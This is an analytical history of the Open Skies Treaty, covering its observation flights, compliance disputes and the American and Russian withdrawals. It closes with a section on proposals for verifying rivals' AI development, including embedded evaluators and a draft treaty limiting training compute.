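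The treaty could enter into force only after 20 states had ratified it, including the depositaries and every signatory with a passive quota of at least eight. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine therefore all had to ratify before anyone could fly under it. According to the ratification dates in the Tractatenblad, Russia and Belarus were the last of the required states to do so, on 2 November 2001, and the treaty entered into force 60 days later. No similar condition applies to keeping it in force. If a state with a quota of 42 leaves, the treaty continues for the others under the same rules, but they have fewer places to fly.

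## Flights and disputes, 2002–2019

The US Senate approved the treaty in 1993 with no opposing votes, according to Bell and Wier's *Open Skies Treaty* (2019), but the wait for Russia and Belarus delayed its entry into force until almost ten years after the signing. Flights soon became routine. The parties made their 500th flight in August 2008 and their 1,000th in August 2013, according to the timeline in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on Open Skies*. The Congressional Research Service (2019) counted 1,500 by early October 2019. That is about 75 flights a year until 2008, 100 a year from 2008 to 2013, and a little over 80 a year after that, even though the last period includes a year with hardly any flights.

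### Who flew over whom

NATO members did not fly over one another, so the flights were mainly between NATO countries and the former Soviet Union. The researchers Alexander Graef and Moritz Kütt compiled the flight records for 2002–2019 from data a NATO source gave them. About 94 per cent of the flights went over European states, including Russia, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *What the United States loses by quitting the Open Skies treaty*. Russia made more than 87 per cent of its flights over Europe and Canada. Western countries also observed states other than Russia. Ukraine, Georgia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina together received more than 40 per cent of the flights by European members and Canada, according to The Wilson Quarterly.

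Russia and Belarus received about 500 flights. *Attack on the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), from the German research institute SWP, estimates that the United States took part in about 200 of them, while Russia made about 70 flights over the United States between 2002 and 2016. In *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), Russia's Foreign Ministry puts the ratio of American to Russian flights nearer two to one.

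The United States' observation aircraft were nearly 60 years old, and in 2017 it completed only 64 per cent of its scheduled flights over Russia, according to a letter by Defense Secretary James Mattis cited in *The Importance of the Open Skies Treaty* (Woolf, 2019). On one mission in 2016, a cabin fire forced the crew to make an emergency landing in Russia.

The Russian ministry had a reasonable complaint about the right to buy copies of other parties' pictures. The treaty gave each country equal rights, but a large alliance could get more out of them. Poland could buy a German picture of Russia, while Russia had no friendly state from which to buy a picture of Germany, because Germany's allies never flew over Germany.

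### Ukraine in 2014 and 2018

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and Western governments feared that it would invade more of Ukraine. Between March and July, Western states made 22 flights over western Russia and Ukraine, by SWP's count. Ukraine also invited the United States and other parties to make an extra flight along its border, where they could observe Russian troops on the other side. European governments could share photographs from these flights without waiting for the United States to declassify anything.

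The Russian government also claims the flights as a success. Its Foreign Ministry counts 19 observation flights near the Ukrainian border and says they proved there was no Russian build-up. Andrei Kelin, the Russian ambassador in London, argues in RUSI's *Open Skies Clouded by Sham and Ambiguity* that discussing the results in Vienna helped to allay suspicion. Woolf, however, treats the Russian troop concentrations as fact when she describes the flight along the border. The parties had access to the same pictures yet described the situation in opposite ways. Troops may have moved between flights, and "build-up" is also a judgement. A photograph can show that a hundred tanks stood in a field one morning, but analysts still have to decide whether that is unusual and why the tanks are there.

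The parties also lost access where they most needed it. A joint American and Czech mission planned for mid-April did not take place. American officials said Russia had cancelled it to limit observation of its forces near Ukraine. Russia said the Americans had asked for a day's delay and then never arrived (TASS, *US stance on Open Skies Treaty non-constructive*, 2014). In July a civilian airliner was shot down over eastern Ukraine. Eleven months later Rose Gottemoeller, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said the United States had been unable to fly near either side of the border since the shootdown, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The treaty therefore gave the United States no pictures of the border for most of the war's first year.

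The flights did not prevent Russia's annexation of Crimea or the war in eastern Ukraine. Schelling had recommended observation for governments that might attack out of fear, not for one that had decided to take territory.

In late November 2018 Russia attacked Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, and on 6 December an American aircraft made another extra flight over Ukraine at Ukraine's request. Bell and Wier value the flight for producing pictures that other governments could share and trust. The Pentagon said it had timed the flight to reaffirm the American commitment to Ukraine, and observers thought the aircraft had probably stayed away from the contested areas, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. If they were right, the pictures probably mattered less than the aircraft's arrival. The arrival may have reassured Ukraine, but it showed support for one side and came too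 late to protect the ships.

### The limit over Kaliningrad

In June 2014 Russia announced that no observation flight could cover more than 500 kilometres over Kaliningrad, a small, heavily militarised piece of Russia between Poland and Lithuania. By then the limit for a whole flight from Kubinka, near Moscow, had risen from the 5,000 kilometres in the treaty's original text to 5,500.

Russia's practical case was about air traffic. It says that between 2012 and 2014 some crews used about 1,600 kilometres of their allowance to fly back and forth over the region, which disrupted its only international airport. Russia also says it tried to agree on some restraint before acting alone. A Polish flight in April 2014 seems to have finally prompted it to act. SWP accepts that the flight closed the local airspace for hours, but says Poland was within its rights.

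Russia's legal case is weaker. A party may set a separate limit for a detached territory if it lies more than 600 kilometres from the mainland or is too far from a designated airfield. *The End of the Open Skies Treaty and the Politics of Compliance* (Graef 2020) points out that neither condition applies to Kaliningrad. Russia could set a limit for flights from the new airfield it had designated in the region, but not for those from Kubinka. Under a 2004 Consultative Commission decision, a party may not reduce the maximum distance from an existing airfield. Russia answers that the total is still 5,500 kilometres and that the United States has a separate limit for Alaska. But Alaska is about 800 kilometres from the rest of the United States, so it meets the 600-kilometre condition.

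Russia says that a single flight within the 500-kilometre limit can still photograph 77 to 98 per cent of the region. The lower figure is plausible for a camera with a very wide view. The region covers about 15,000 square kilometres. A camera that photographed a strip 23 kilometres wide would cover 11,500 of them, or 77 per cent, on a 500-kilometre route if no strips overlapped. On a route of 1,600 kilometres, the same camera could cover the whole region more than twice. The limit would reduce coverage much more for a crew with a narrower camera view, or with cloud over part of the route. OSW's *Crocodile tears* (2020), a commentary from a Warsaw research centre, says that the limit made full overflights impossible.

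Russia thus had a real problem with air traffic, but it responded by changing a rule on its own. In February 2020 it let the United States, Lithuania and Estonia fly 505 kilometres over the region. Graef could not tell whether this was a gesture of goodwill or an attempt to look reasonable before the expected American withdrawal.

### Georgia and the year without quota flights

Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent states after its war with Georgia in August 2008. The treaty requires observation flights to stay at least ten kilometres from the border with a non-member state, and according to the Heritage Foundation (2020), Russia has applied this rule to its borders with the two regions since May 2010. The rule would apply if the regions were states, since neither has joined the treaty, but no other party recognises them as states.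 Georgia saw the restriction as a denial of its sovereignty.

The strip covers about 0.02 per cent of Russian territory. An aircraft flying along its edge can photograph most or all of it anyway, since the panoramic cameras on American aircraft cover more than ten kilometres on each side. Neither government cared mainly about the pictures. In April 2012 Georgia announced that it would no longer carry out its treaty obligations towards Russia and closed its whole territory to Russian flights. It considered the Russian restriction a substantial breach, but none of its Western partners adopted that view. Russia replied, with some justice, that Georgia had committed the larger violation.

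For several years the other parties found ways around the quarrel. Then, at the quota negotiations in October 2017, Russia insisted on a flight over Georgia, and Georgia refused to approve the distribution of flights for anyone. The previous year's allocation should have continued, but there were no quota flights in 2018, and only the extra flight over Ukraine in December went ahead. Moscow blamed Georgia, and Kelin accused the United States of inciting it. Bell and Wier blame the United States and its partners, who had prepared a way around the dispute in earlier years but neglected to do so this time.

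An earlier dispute had caused much less damage. Turkey, which does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus, has vetoed its membership since 2002. From January 2011 to July 2013, Greece insisted on putting Cyprus's application on the Commission's agenda and Turkey refused, so the Commission could not conduct its normal business. Flights continued without regular meetings, with 95 in 2011 and 100 in 2012, but the parties could not manage for a year without an agreed list of flights.

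In April 2018 Russia lifted its restriction on the strip on condition that Georgia accept Russian flights, but Georgia did not accept them. At the next negotiations, in October, Russia did not ask for a flight over Georgia, so the parties could agree on quotas for 2019. The compromise restored the flights but did not settle the dispute, and in April 2019 Russia again kept a mission by Sweden, Germany and the United States out of the strip.

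### Refused flights over Turkey and a Russian exercise

Turkey, like Russia, refused a flight near a sensitive border. In February 2016 it turned down a Russian mission along its border with Syria, where Russia was fighting in the civil war, and over airfields that housed NATO warplanes. Russian officials complained that Turkey gave no explanation, according to Wikipedia's *Treaty on Open Skies*. Turkey denied breaking the treaty, which would not have allowed it to refuse the flight for security reasons, if those were its reasons.

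In September 2019 a joint American and Canadian mission was due to observe Tsentr, a large Russian military exercise. Russia had approved the plan, but on 20 September it refused to let the crew fly the second segment. It said that the area had too many aircraft and air-defence units for a safe flight, and that it had offered other dates and extra time, which the visitors declined. The United States counted the refusal as a violation. Graef notes that the treaty accepts flight safety as a reason only in connection with bad weather.

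This refusal seems more serious to me than its length would suggest if one looks only at the map.

An exercise can conceal preparations for an attack, so neighbours especially want to see it. The air traffic may well have been dangerous, but a host could make the same argument about almost any large exercise.

### American counter-restrictions

The United States decided in 2016 that Russia was not meeting its obligations, and from 2017 it restricted Russian flights in return. It limited flights over Hawaii, the home of its Pacific Fleet, and around missile interceptors in Alaska, and it stopped Russian crews from staying overnight at bases in Georgia and South Dakota. Russia then opened fewer of its bases to American flights from 1 January 2018 (The Moscow Times, 2017).

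Russia argues that these measures broke the treaty too. The limit over Hawaii was 900 kilometres from a refuelling airfield, whereas the treaty sets distances only from designated Open Skies airfields. By Russia's calculation, the limit should in any case have been at least 1,160 kilometres. Russia also says that the loss of overnight stops at two Alaskan airfields forced crews to work 14 to 16 hours. The United States presented its restrictions as a response to Russian violations, but its limit over Hawaii closely resembled the Russian limit over Kaliningrad that it was protesting.

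Negotiation worked better. In 2016 Russia lifted its altitude restrictions over Chechnya, and the United States opened all its island territories to observation flights, as Russia had long requested. In June 2017 Russia said it would stop closing airspace when important officials were present. These were minor issues, and neither government had to give up a claim about territory to settle them.

### The quarrel over digital cameras

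Manufacturers were making less and less film for aerial cameras, and the parties had discussed switching to digital cameras for about a decade, as Brookings' *The case for Open Skies* notes. Russia, which had resisted electronic cameras during the negotiations, became the first party to use them.

The limit on image sharpness and the method of enforcing it stayed the same, but the crew brings home digital files instead of a film negative. Approved software converts the files into a format that all the parties can read. Analysts can enhance them on a computer and compare them with earlier files without scanning film.

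American military officials worried about this processing. Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in March 2016 that digital techniques would give Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on American bases, ports and critical infrastructure. Bell and Wier reply that Russia could process commercial satellite images in the same way. Graef calls the danger far-fetched but adds that outsiders cannot check claims based on classified evidence.

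Woolf reports a more persuasive version of the objection, that the pictures could make up for weaknesses in Russia's satellites. The United States had excellent satellites, so the same photograph was worth more to Russia. But this was also true of photographs taken on film, and the United States could have narrowed any gap in cameras by replacing its own.

The United States twice held up certification of Russian aircraft. When the parties inspected Russia's first aircraft with a digital camera, an An-30B, in September 2013, only the American experts refused to approve it, according to the Russian ministry, and they consented eight months later. In June 2016 the United States accepted digital cameras on the longer-range Tu-154, which Russia flew over American territory. On 11 September 2018 it alone among 23 countries refused to certify a newer aircraft, the Tu-214, although the parties had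 already approved the same camera on two other Russian aircraft.

Russia called the second refusal a breach and said the Americans had given no reason. A State Department official told the Senate on 18 September that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. The government reversed its decision the next day and certified the aircraft on 24 September (Reif, 2018, *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*). The department then said the inspections had shown that the aircraft and its camera met every requirement.

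Congress had made these decisions harder by requiring a report 30 days, and later 90 days, before the administration approved any new Russian aircraft or sensor. It also attached conditions to the funding for American digital cameras. According to the Arms Control Association, the White House had warned that blocking this funding would prevent the United States from keeping pace with Russia's upgrades.

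### Did the flights build confidence?

At the Senate hearings in 1992, experts and officials broadly agreed that neither Washington nor Moscow would learn much from the flights. They expected the United States to gain indirectly, if allies without satellites felt safer. Some of those allies later spent heavily on the flights. Germany, which lost its observation aircraft in a crash in 1997, bought a new one in 2017. This is good evidence that Germany valued the pictures, but it does not show that the flights made Germany feel safer, since a government may want pictures of a neighbour because it distrusts that neighbour.

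The pictures were useful to Western governments in 2014 because Russia could not easily dismiss them as fakes. Most of the evidence that they reassured anyone about Russia that year comes from Russian officials, who had an obvious interest in claiming that they did.

Many supporters think the contact between crews mattered more. Graef stresses that officers from rival countries regularly sat together in one aircraft, which satellites cannot replicate. Mattis valued the flights as a form of military contact, and The Wilson Quarterly suggests this may have been their greatest benefit. These are informed opinions, but none is supported by a measurement, such as a survey of officers before and after they took part.

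Russia and Georgia continued to fly over each other's territory for several years after their 2008 war, each time with Britain as a partner. Bell and Wier report that no party ever tried to use prohibited equipment on a flight. The State Department acknowledged that the vast majority of missions passed without incident. Contact between crews and officials evidently helped people from hostile countries carry out a complicated job together.

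There is much less evidence that this trust spread to their governments. Relations between Washington and Moscow deteriorated badly while their officers were flying together. They might have deteriorated faster without the flights, but nobody can test that. The officers had no say over whether Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad or the United States limited them over Hawaii.

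## The American and Russian withdrawals and the treaty since, 2020–2026

In October 2019 President Trump signed an internal memorandum about leaving the treaty, according to Graef's *Goodbye, Open Skies?* (2020). His administration then consulted the other parties, and America's allies argued for staying. But on 21 May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave. Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* and Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, both in yearbooks of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe what followed.

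| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2020 | The United States gives six months' notice |
| 6 July 2020 | All 34 parties discuss the withdrawal by video |
| 22 November 2020 | The American withdrawal takes effect |
| 22 December 2020 | Russia demands binding guarantees from the other parties by 1 January |
| 15 January 2021 | Russia announces that it will begin its domestic withdrawal procedures |
| 27 May 2021 | The Biden administration tells Russia that it will not rejoin |
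| 18 June 2021 | Russia gives six months' notice |
| 18 December 2021 | The Russian withdrawal takes effect |

Congress had tried to slow an American exit with a December 2019 law that required the administration to notify Congress at least 120 days before giving notice to the other parties. If Pompeo had told Congress on 21 May, the United States could have given notice on 18 September and left on 18 March 2021, eight weeks into the next presidential term. When Trump signed the law, he claimed that such provisions could not override his constitutional authority over foreign affairs, and his administration did not give Congress the required notice. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) notes that this ensured the withdrawal would be complete before the next term began.

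Peter Jones, who had represented Canada in the treaty negotiations, suggested that the other parties stop the clock at one minute to midnight on 21 November and wait for President-elect Joe Biden to cancel the withdrawal. Diplomats in Vienna reportedly discussed the idea (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*), but the parties did not adopt it.

### The American case

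Pompeo's main complaint was that Russia had broken the treaty by limiting flights over Kaliningrad, barring them from a strip beside Abkhazia and South Ossetia, and refusing one over the 2019 exercise. He also objected that Russia had designated a refuelling airfield in Crimea, which he saw as an attempt to win acceptance of the annexation.

Twelve European governments said they shared the American concerns about Russia's violations but still found the treaty "functioning and useful". The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said he and his French, Polish and British counterparts had repeatedly told Pompeo that Russia's conduct did not justify leaving. Poland, however, added that efforts to bring Russia back into compliance had failed.

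Pompeo said the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. But *U.S. to Withdraw From Open Skies Treaty* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Ford would not name a step Russia would have to take when reporters asked him. Russia had already made some concessions that spring. It had allowed the slightly longer flight over Kaliningrad, and an American ambassador reported that it had promised to be less reluctant about flights over a major exercise. It was much less likely to give way on Crimea or the Georgian regions, where the underlying dispute was about who owned the territory.

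SWP points out that Washington never claimed a material breach, meaning a violation serious enough to let the other parties suspend a treaty. It used its right to withdraw instead, so it did not have to prove a violation.

Withdrawal made little sense as a way to regain access. Russia had closed a narrow strip of its territory and restricted flights over one region, whereas leaving ended the United States' right to fly over any of Russia. The violations better justify leaving if the aim was to show that a country could not break an agreement and keep its benefits.

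Pompeo also alleged that Russia seemed to be using the pictures to plan strikes on infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision-guided weapons. William Evanina, the head of American counterintelligence, said in Intelligence Community News' *ODNI leaders comment on Open Skies treaty* that Russia had for years used the flights to collect intelligence on civilian infrastructure and other sensitive sites. Ford said he was not free to explain the evidence and conceded that the practice was "not a violation per se". Targeting is not one of the purposes for which the treaty reserves the pictures, but outsiders cannot judge the charge without the evidence.

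American officers disagreed about how much Russia gained from the flights. In 2016 Lieutenant General Stewart warned about digital cameras, but that same year Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who had run the Navy's strategic missile programme, told Congress that the flights were "of only incremental value" compared with Russia's other sources.

The United States had also used its flights for military intelligence. A former senior official told Reif and Bugos (*Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints*, 2020) that the United States and its allies had photographed Russian railways, which are hard to capture in a single satellite pass. The pictures helped them work out how Russia might transport its forces, including nuclear warheads. They had also previewed sites they were due to inspect under nuclear treaties, and photographed the nuclear test site at Novaya Zemlya. The United States flew over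 Russia far more often than Russia flew over the United States, so it had more opportunities to gather intelligence.

A photograph of a railway can help a government judge whether its rival is preparing for war, but it can also help it choose which bridge to bomb. As relations between the United States and Russia worsened, American officials had more reason to worry that Russia would use the photographs to choose targets, even where they revealed no more than earlier ones had.

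The administration also argued that satellites had made the flights obsolete. Marshall Billingslea, Trump's envoy for arms control, said anyone could download within seconds commercial images that met the treaty's original purpose. Senator Tom Cotton said the treaty was as irrelevant as a video recorder or cassette deck, according to TRT World.

Critics replied that the administration's arguments were inconsistent, because Russia can buy commercial images too. If those images are good enough to replace American flights over Russia, they should also give Russia most of what it learned from flying over the United States. The administration could answer that Russian aircraft saw something commercial satellites miss, but then American aircraft over Russia would have had the same advantage.

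The satellite argument is still fairly convincing for the United States' own needs. US military satellites can photograph Russian bases without advance notice or a Russian escort. The aircraft's advantage had also shrunk, because by the end of 2021 the parties were using only ordinary cameras and video cameras, not the infrared scanners that the treaty allowed and satellites could not easily match. Aircraft could still fly below cloud and choose their route, while satellites have to keep to their orbits.

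### Why an ally without satellites wanted the flights

A photograph is worth less to a government that already has a similar one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States and Lithuania both want recent pictures of 100 Russian military sites. American satellites have already photographed 90 of them, and Lithuania has no satellite pictures of its own. If a shared observation flight photographs 20 sites, including 18 that the satellites have covered, the United States gets pictures of 2 sites it lacked and Lithuania gets pictures of 20.

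The United States could close this gap by sharing its satellite pictures with Lithuania. In its *DOD Statement on Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*, the Department of Defense promised to explore ways to give allies more imagery. Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, warned that this would be slow because officials would have to downgrade secret pictures and then coordinate with allies that had different rules for handling them. He also expected opponents to dismiss commercial images as doctored or biased.

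Lithuania would also have to trust Washington's choice of what to pass on. On a shared flight, it can ask for a route over the places that worry it most, and its own officers can see where the aircraft goes. Former secretary of state George Shultz, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described the treaty as some allies' "only means" of easing security concerns through timely aerial images.

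The United States could use the shared pictures to convince its allies without revealing what its satellites could do, a benefit that the count of new sites leaves out. That matters only when the United States needs to persuade others, so an administration that cared less about its allies' opinion would see less value in the flights.

Pompeo said the United States would probably have left long ago if its allies had not valued the treaty, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The United States had thus stayed in the treaty partly for its allies' sake, and the Trump administration decided this was no longer worth the trouble.

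The two American aircraft were very old, which was a reason to replace them or fly less, but a weak reason to leave the treaty. Cotton said that leaving would save nearly a quarter of a billion dollars on replacements, according to NPR (2020), while Russia had already modernised its own aircraft. But Congress had provided $41.5 million towards replacing the American aircraft for the 2020 fiscal year, and the Air Force had planned to request another $76 million. Defense Secretary Mark Esper halted the spending while the administration was deciding whether to leave, and the Air Force cancelled the programme in July 2020. The United States could also have joined flights on its allies' aircraft, as countries without their own often did.

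### How shared pictures became a reason for Russia to leave

Russia could have gained from staying in the treaty. Graef calculated that only 14 per cent of its flights had gone over the United States, and Russia was able to move these to Europe, where it could still photograph American bases, when the parties distributed the flights for 2021. Reif and Bugos (2020) reported in *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions* that Russia flew over Germany in August 2020 on a route that included Ramstein, a large American air base. After November the United States would have no right to fly over Russia in return.

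Russian officials at first suggested that Russia would stay in the treaty. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said in May that an American exit would not end it (Shah 2020, *ELN Live Brief on the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*). But on 12 November Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov set two conditions for staying. The other parties had to confirm in writing that they would allow flights over all their territory, including American bases, and that they would not give the United States any data from flights over Russia.

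The condition about bases added little, because the treaty already prevented a host from closing an area for security reasons and Germany had just let Russia fly over Ramstein. Members of Congress worried that the United States had no agreements requiring its allies to warn it of such flights, but a warning would not have stopped Russia from taking pictures.

The condition about data was harder to meet because any party could obtain the pictures from any flight. While the United States belonged to the treaty, it could buy pictures of a Russian base taken on a German flight, but it also had to let Russia photograph bases on American territory. Once it left, it closed that territory to Russian flights. Most of the remaining parties were its allies, however, and any of them could buy the German pictures and pass them on. Washington might then keep receiving pictures of Russia without being open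 to observation itself. The sharing rule had helped small states, but now Russia had to worry that any of dozens of countries might leak the pictures.

The treaty already restricted the pictures to its parties, but Russia did not expect NATO members to obey this rule, so it wanted a further promise. *Open Skies Treaty: Options in Case of US Withdrawal* explains why this suspicion was reasonable. A NATO member that discovered a threat to the alliance would find it very hard to hide this from the United States, the main provider of European security, and might not even be able to keep the data out of NATO's joint structures. Russia would also have found it very hard to check a promise, since an ally could copy a digital file without leaving a trace that Russia could inspect.

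A leak would probably have done Russia limited military harm. If American satellites were as good as the Trump administration claimed, they had already photographed most of what an Open Skies aircraft could see. Graef thought the dispute was more about Russia's status relative to the United States than about sensitive intelligence. He recommended that the remaining parties publicly confirm that they would not share the data with non-members and explain what technical measures could prevent such sharing.

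Russia still had a fair complaint about reciprocity. If a state can leave a treaty and keep receiving its benefits through allies, it escapes observation while giving up little. Other parties then have less reason to keep allowing observation themselves.

The parties might have settled this in the Consultative Commission. Russia submitted a draft decision on data security there in late 2020, and the parties agreed to discuss it on 25 January 2021. But on 17 December President Vladimir Putin said that Russia could not let NATO members fly over it and make everything available to the Americans. Five days later the Foreign Ministry demanded that the other parties accept the draft in a legally binding form by 1 January. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) calls this an unexpected ultimatum. More than thirty governments had ten days over Christmas to approve a text their diplomats had not finished discussing.

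Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum on 30 December but offered to keep talking in the Commission. Russia announced its withdrawal procedures on 15 January, ten days before the planned discussion. It had also stopped its own flights, and its quarantine rules for visiting crews had made timely flights over Russia practically impossible. If Russia had mainly wanted guarantees, it would probably have waited for the discussion.

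For the next few months, Russian officials said they could still change course if the United States rejoined the treaty. As a candidate, Biden had condemned the American withdrawal, and he gave State Department posts to supporters of the treaty, including Alexandra Bell, who had defended it with Wier in 2019. But rejoining would have been difficult. *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (Krepon 2020) includes an analysis by the law professor David Koplow, who pointed out that the US Constitution requires a two-thirds Senate vote to enter a treaty but sets no procedure for leaving one. Biden would have had to win that vote, find a way around it or argue that Trump's withdrawal had been illegal. Russia also said it would not accept any special procedure to ease an American return.

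On 31 March 2021 the State Department told allies that rejoining a treaty "that Russia continues to violate" would send the "wrong message" and weaken the American position on arms control more broadly. Biden's refusal to rejoin does not show that he thought Trump had been right to leave, because rejoining was harder than staying would have been. Staying in 2020 would have required no vote, but returning in 2021 meant a contested Senate vote while Russia was still restricting flights. The Air Force was also preparing to fly its two observation aircraft to Arizona for storage.

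Washington told Moscow of its decision on 27 May, eight days after the lower house of the Russian parliament approved withdrawal. At the conference of the parties in July, Ryabkov blamed the United States for destroying the balance of rights and obligations, and the other parties for refusing the guarantees. *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) quotes him as telling them, "The train has left."

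Russia probably saw little value in a treaty without the United States. By leaving, it gave up the right to photograph American bases in Europe, a right that critics of Trump's decision had expected it to value highly. Fear of leaks may have contributed to Russia's withdrawal, but it did little to find out whether the other parties would address that fear.

After 18 December 2021, no party had the right to fly over Russia under the treaty. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Some of its troops attacked from Belarus, which was not due to receive any observation flights in 2022 either. Russia had begun to withdraw from the treaty more than a year before the invasion, so the timing does not prove that it left to hide its preparations. Satellites still photographed the build-up, but European governments without satellites could no longer send their own officers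 to observe it from the air.

### What is left

While the United States was still planning to leave, Steven Pifer of the Brookings Institution asked what the point of the treaty would be if Russia left too. Thirty-two parties remained after both withdrawals, but they have few places to fly. Now that Finland and Sweden have joined NATO, 28 of the 32 are members of the alliance, and NATO members do not fly over each other. The other four are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine, and the war has presumably ruled out ordinary observation flights over Ukraine.

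Belarus is still a party but has no practical way to conduct flights. It used to share Russia's quota and equipment. In October 2025, Vasily Pavlov of the Belarusian Foreign Ministry told the treaty's fifth review conference that his country would stay, although it had no observation aircraft, trained staff or suitable infrastructure of its own. According to *MFA* (2025), a report by the Belarusian state news agency BelTA, he said Belarus had asked Germany and Romania about leasing an aircraft, and they had replied that talks were impossible in the current military and political situation.

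Pavlov said Belarus was staying in the treaty to preserve it as part of a wider set of arms control agreements, not because of its value to Belarus. Membership also gives Belarusian officials one of their few remaining forums for meeting NATO governments, and it costs little while no observation flights are taking place.

He claimed that the two withdrawals had reduced the area the treaty covers by 80 per cent, which is too high. Russia and the United States together cover about 27 million square kilometres, and Canada, which is still a party, covers about 10 million. Even if the other 31 parties had no land, the reduction would be about 73 per cent. The actual figure is probably a little over 60 per cent. The military loss is proportionally greater, because few parties have reason to inspect Canada.

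This leaves Bosnia and Herzegovina as a popular destination. Its defence ministry announced three observation flights for 2026:

- On 18–22 May, a German Airbus A319 with representatives of Croatia, France, the Czech Republic and Hungary (Avaz (2026)).
- On 15–19 June, a Turkish aircraft with teams from Britain and Slovakia (RTV Slon (2026)).
- On 7–11 September, a Romanian An-30 with Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Spain and Portugal (RTV Slon).

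If all three went ahead as planned, 14 countries sent people to observe one small state that threatens none of them. The ministry told citizens each time that they had no reason to be alarmed. Such flights may still be useful in a region that was at war in the 1990s, especially when neighbours such as Croatia take part. They also give crews practice and keep certified aircraft in service. Germany's A319 was still awaiting certification when Russia left.

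Graef warned that, without access to Russia, some parties might find it too expensive to keep flying over friendly countries. Canada had made more than half of its flights over Russia and Belarus, and Sweden had decided to stop leasing its aircraft to others. Supporters have proposed new uses for the treaty, such as Arctic flights, environmental monitoring and disaster relief. Germany used its new aircraft to photograph the floods of July 2021, but did so outside the treaty, whose quotas, sealed cameras and foreign escorts are unnecessary for such flights among countries that trust each other.

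The remaining parties can still respond to a crisis faster than if they had to build a new system. Georgia, for example, could invite an extra flight along its border, as Ukraine did in 2014. The crew could record activity on the Georgian side and perhaps several kilometres beyond it, but could not fly into Russia to see what was approaching.

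## Proposals and agreements for observing rivals' AI development, 2021–2026

While the United States and Russia were leaving the Open Skies Treaty, writers on AI policy were borrowing ideas from arms control. Their early proposals dealt mainly with armed forces. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, suggested rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, modelled on a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. It also proposed that nuclear powers promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. In 2023 OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, published the results of a workshop on the general-purpose models companies were building. Its suggestions included crisis hotlines, shared incident reports and joint testing. Nearly all of these measures depended on what a government or company chose to disclose.

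In a 2023 study, Baker took up the harder case of a treaty that sets rules for training AI and needs a way to detect violations. He counted a difficulty as manageable if a nuclear verification system had worked despite one at least as bad. For example, states might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimated that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear inspections.

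These conclusions depend on preparations that nobody had made by 2023. Engineers would need an affordable way to check what AI chips are doing without exposing the owner's data. Governments would also need to set up a limited inspection system early so that they could expand it quickly when they wanted to. Baker pointed out that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors started with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

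Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, although an undetected violation would not appear in the record. He expected states to accept less inspection for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a fairly low priority. It has become somewhat more of a priority now that American and Chinese presidents discuss AI at summits.

Baker's cases are treaties that limit or ban nuclear weapons and tests, and do not include Open Skies. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly cite Open Skies as a precedent for opening AI projects to inspection, but do not work out who would choose the sites, how much notice the hosts would get or who would receive the findings. So far, AI writers seem to have used the treaty mostly as proof that hostile states can agree to be observed.

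### Four competing designs

Governments and researchers have since put forward four quite different ways to learn about a rival's AI.

| Design | Who sees what | Whom it binds | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | A government hears of an accident if its rival reports it | The two governments | Nothing |
| Evaluators inside companies | Outside specialists see a company's work from within; rivals see what the specialists or the company publish | Companies that volunteer | Nothing directly |
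| Treaty inspection | An international agency sees chips, training code, data and models | Member states and everyone in their territory | The size of training runs |
| Published research | Everyone sees the research | States that join the deal, and their AI companies | The pace of development |

The proposal to put evaluators inside companies came from the industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted AI companies first to host outside evaluators and then to coordinate the pace of their progress. In the final step, governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised that his company would match the commitment.

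Evaluators who work inside a company could see problems long before a model reaches the public, and much more closely than a foreign government could. But the pledges cover two American companies, which made them voluntarily and could presumably withdraw them. Officials in Beijing would also have to trust specialists working in a rival's laboratory, without the chance to look for themselves, which Schelling valued in the 1955 proposal. Embedded evaluators could still tell the American government a lot about its own companies, which matters for the agreement between Washington and Beijing.

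### Inspection by treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes much further, aiming to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It is an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't test for that capability, so the draft limits the number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), that developers may use for training.

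- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a state must report the run before it starts, hand over the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. If the inspectors do not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead.
- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

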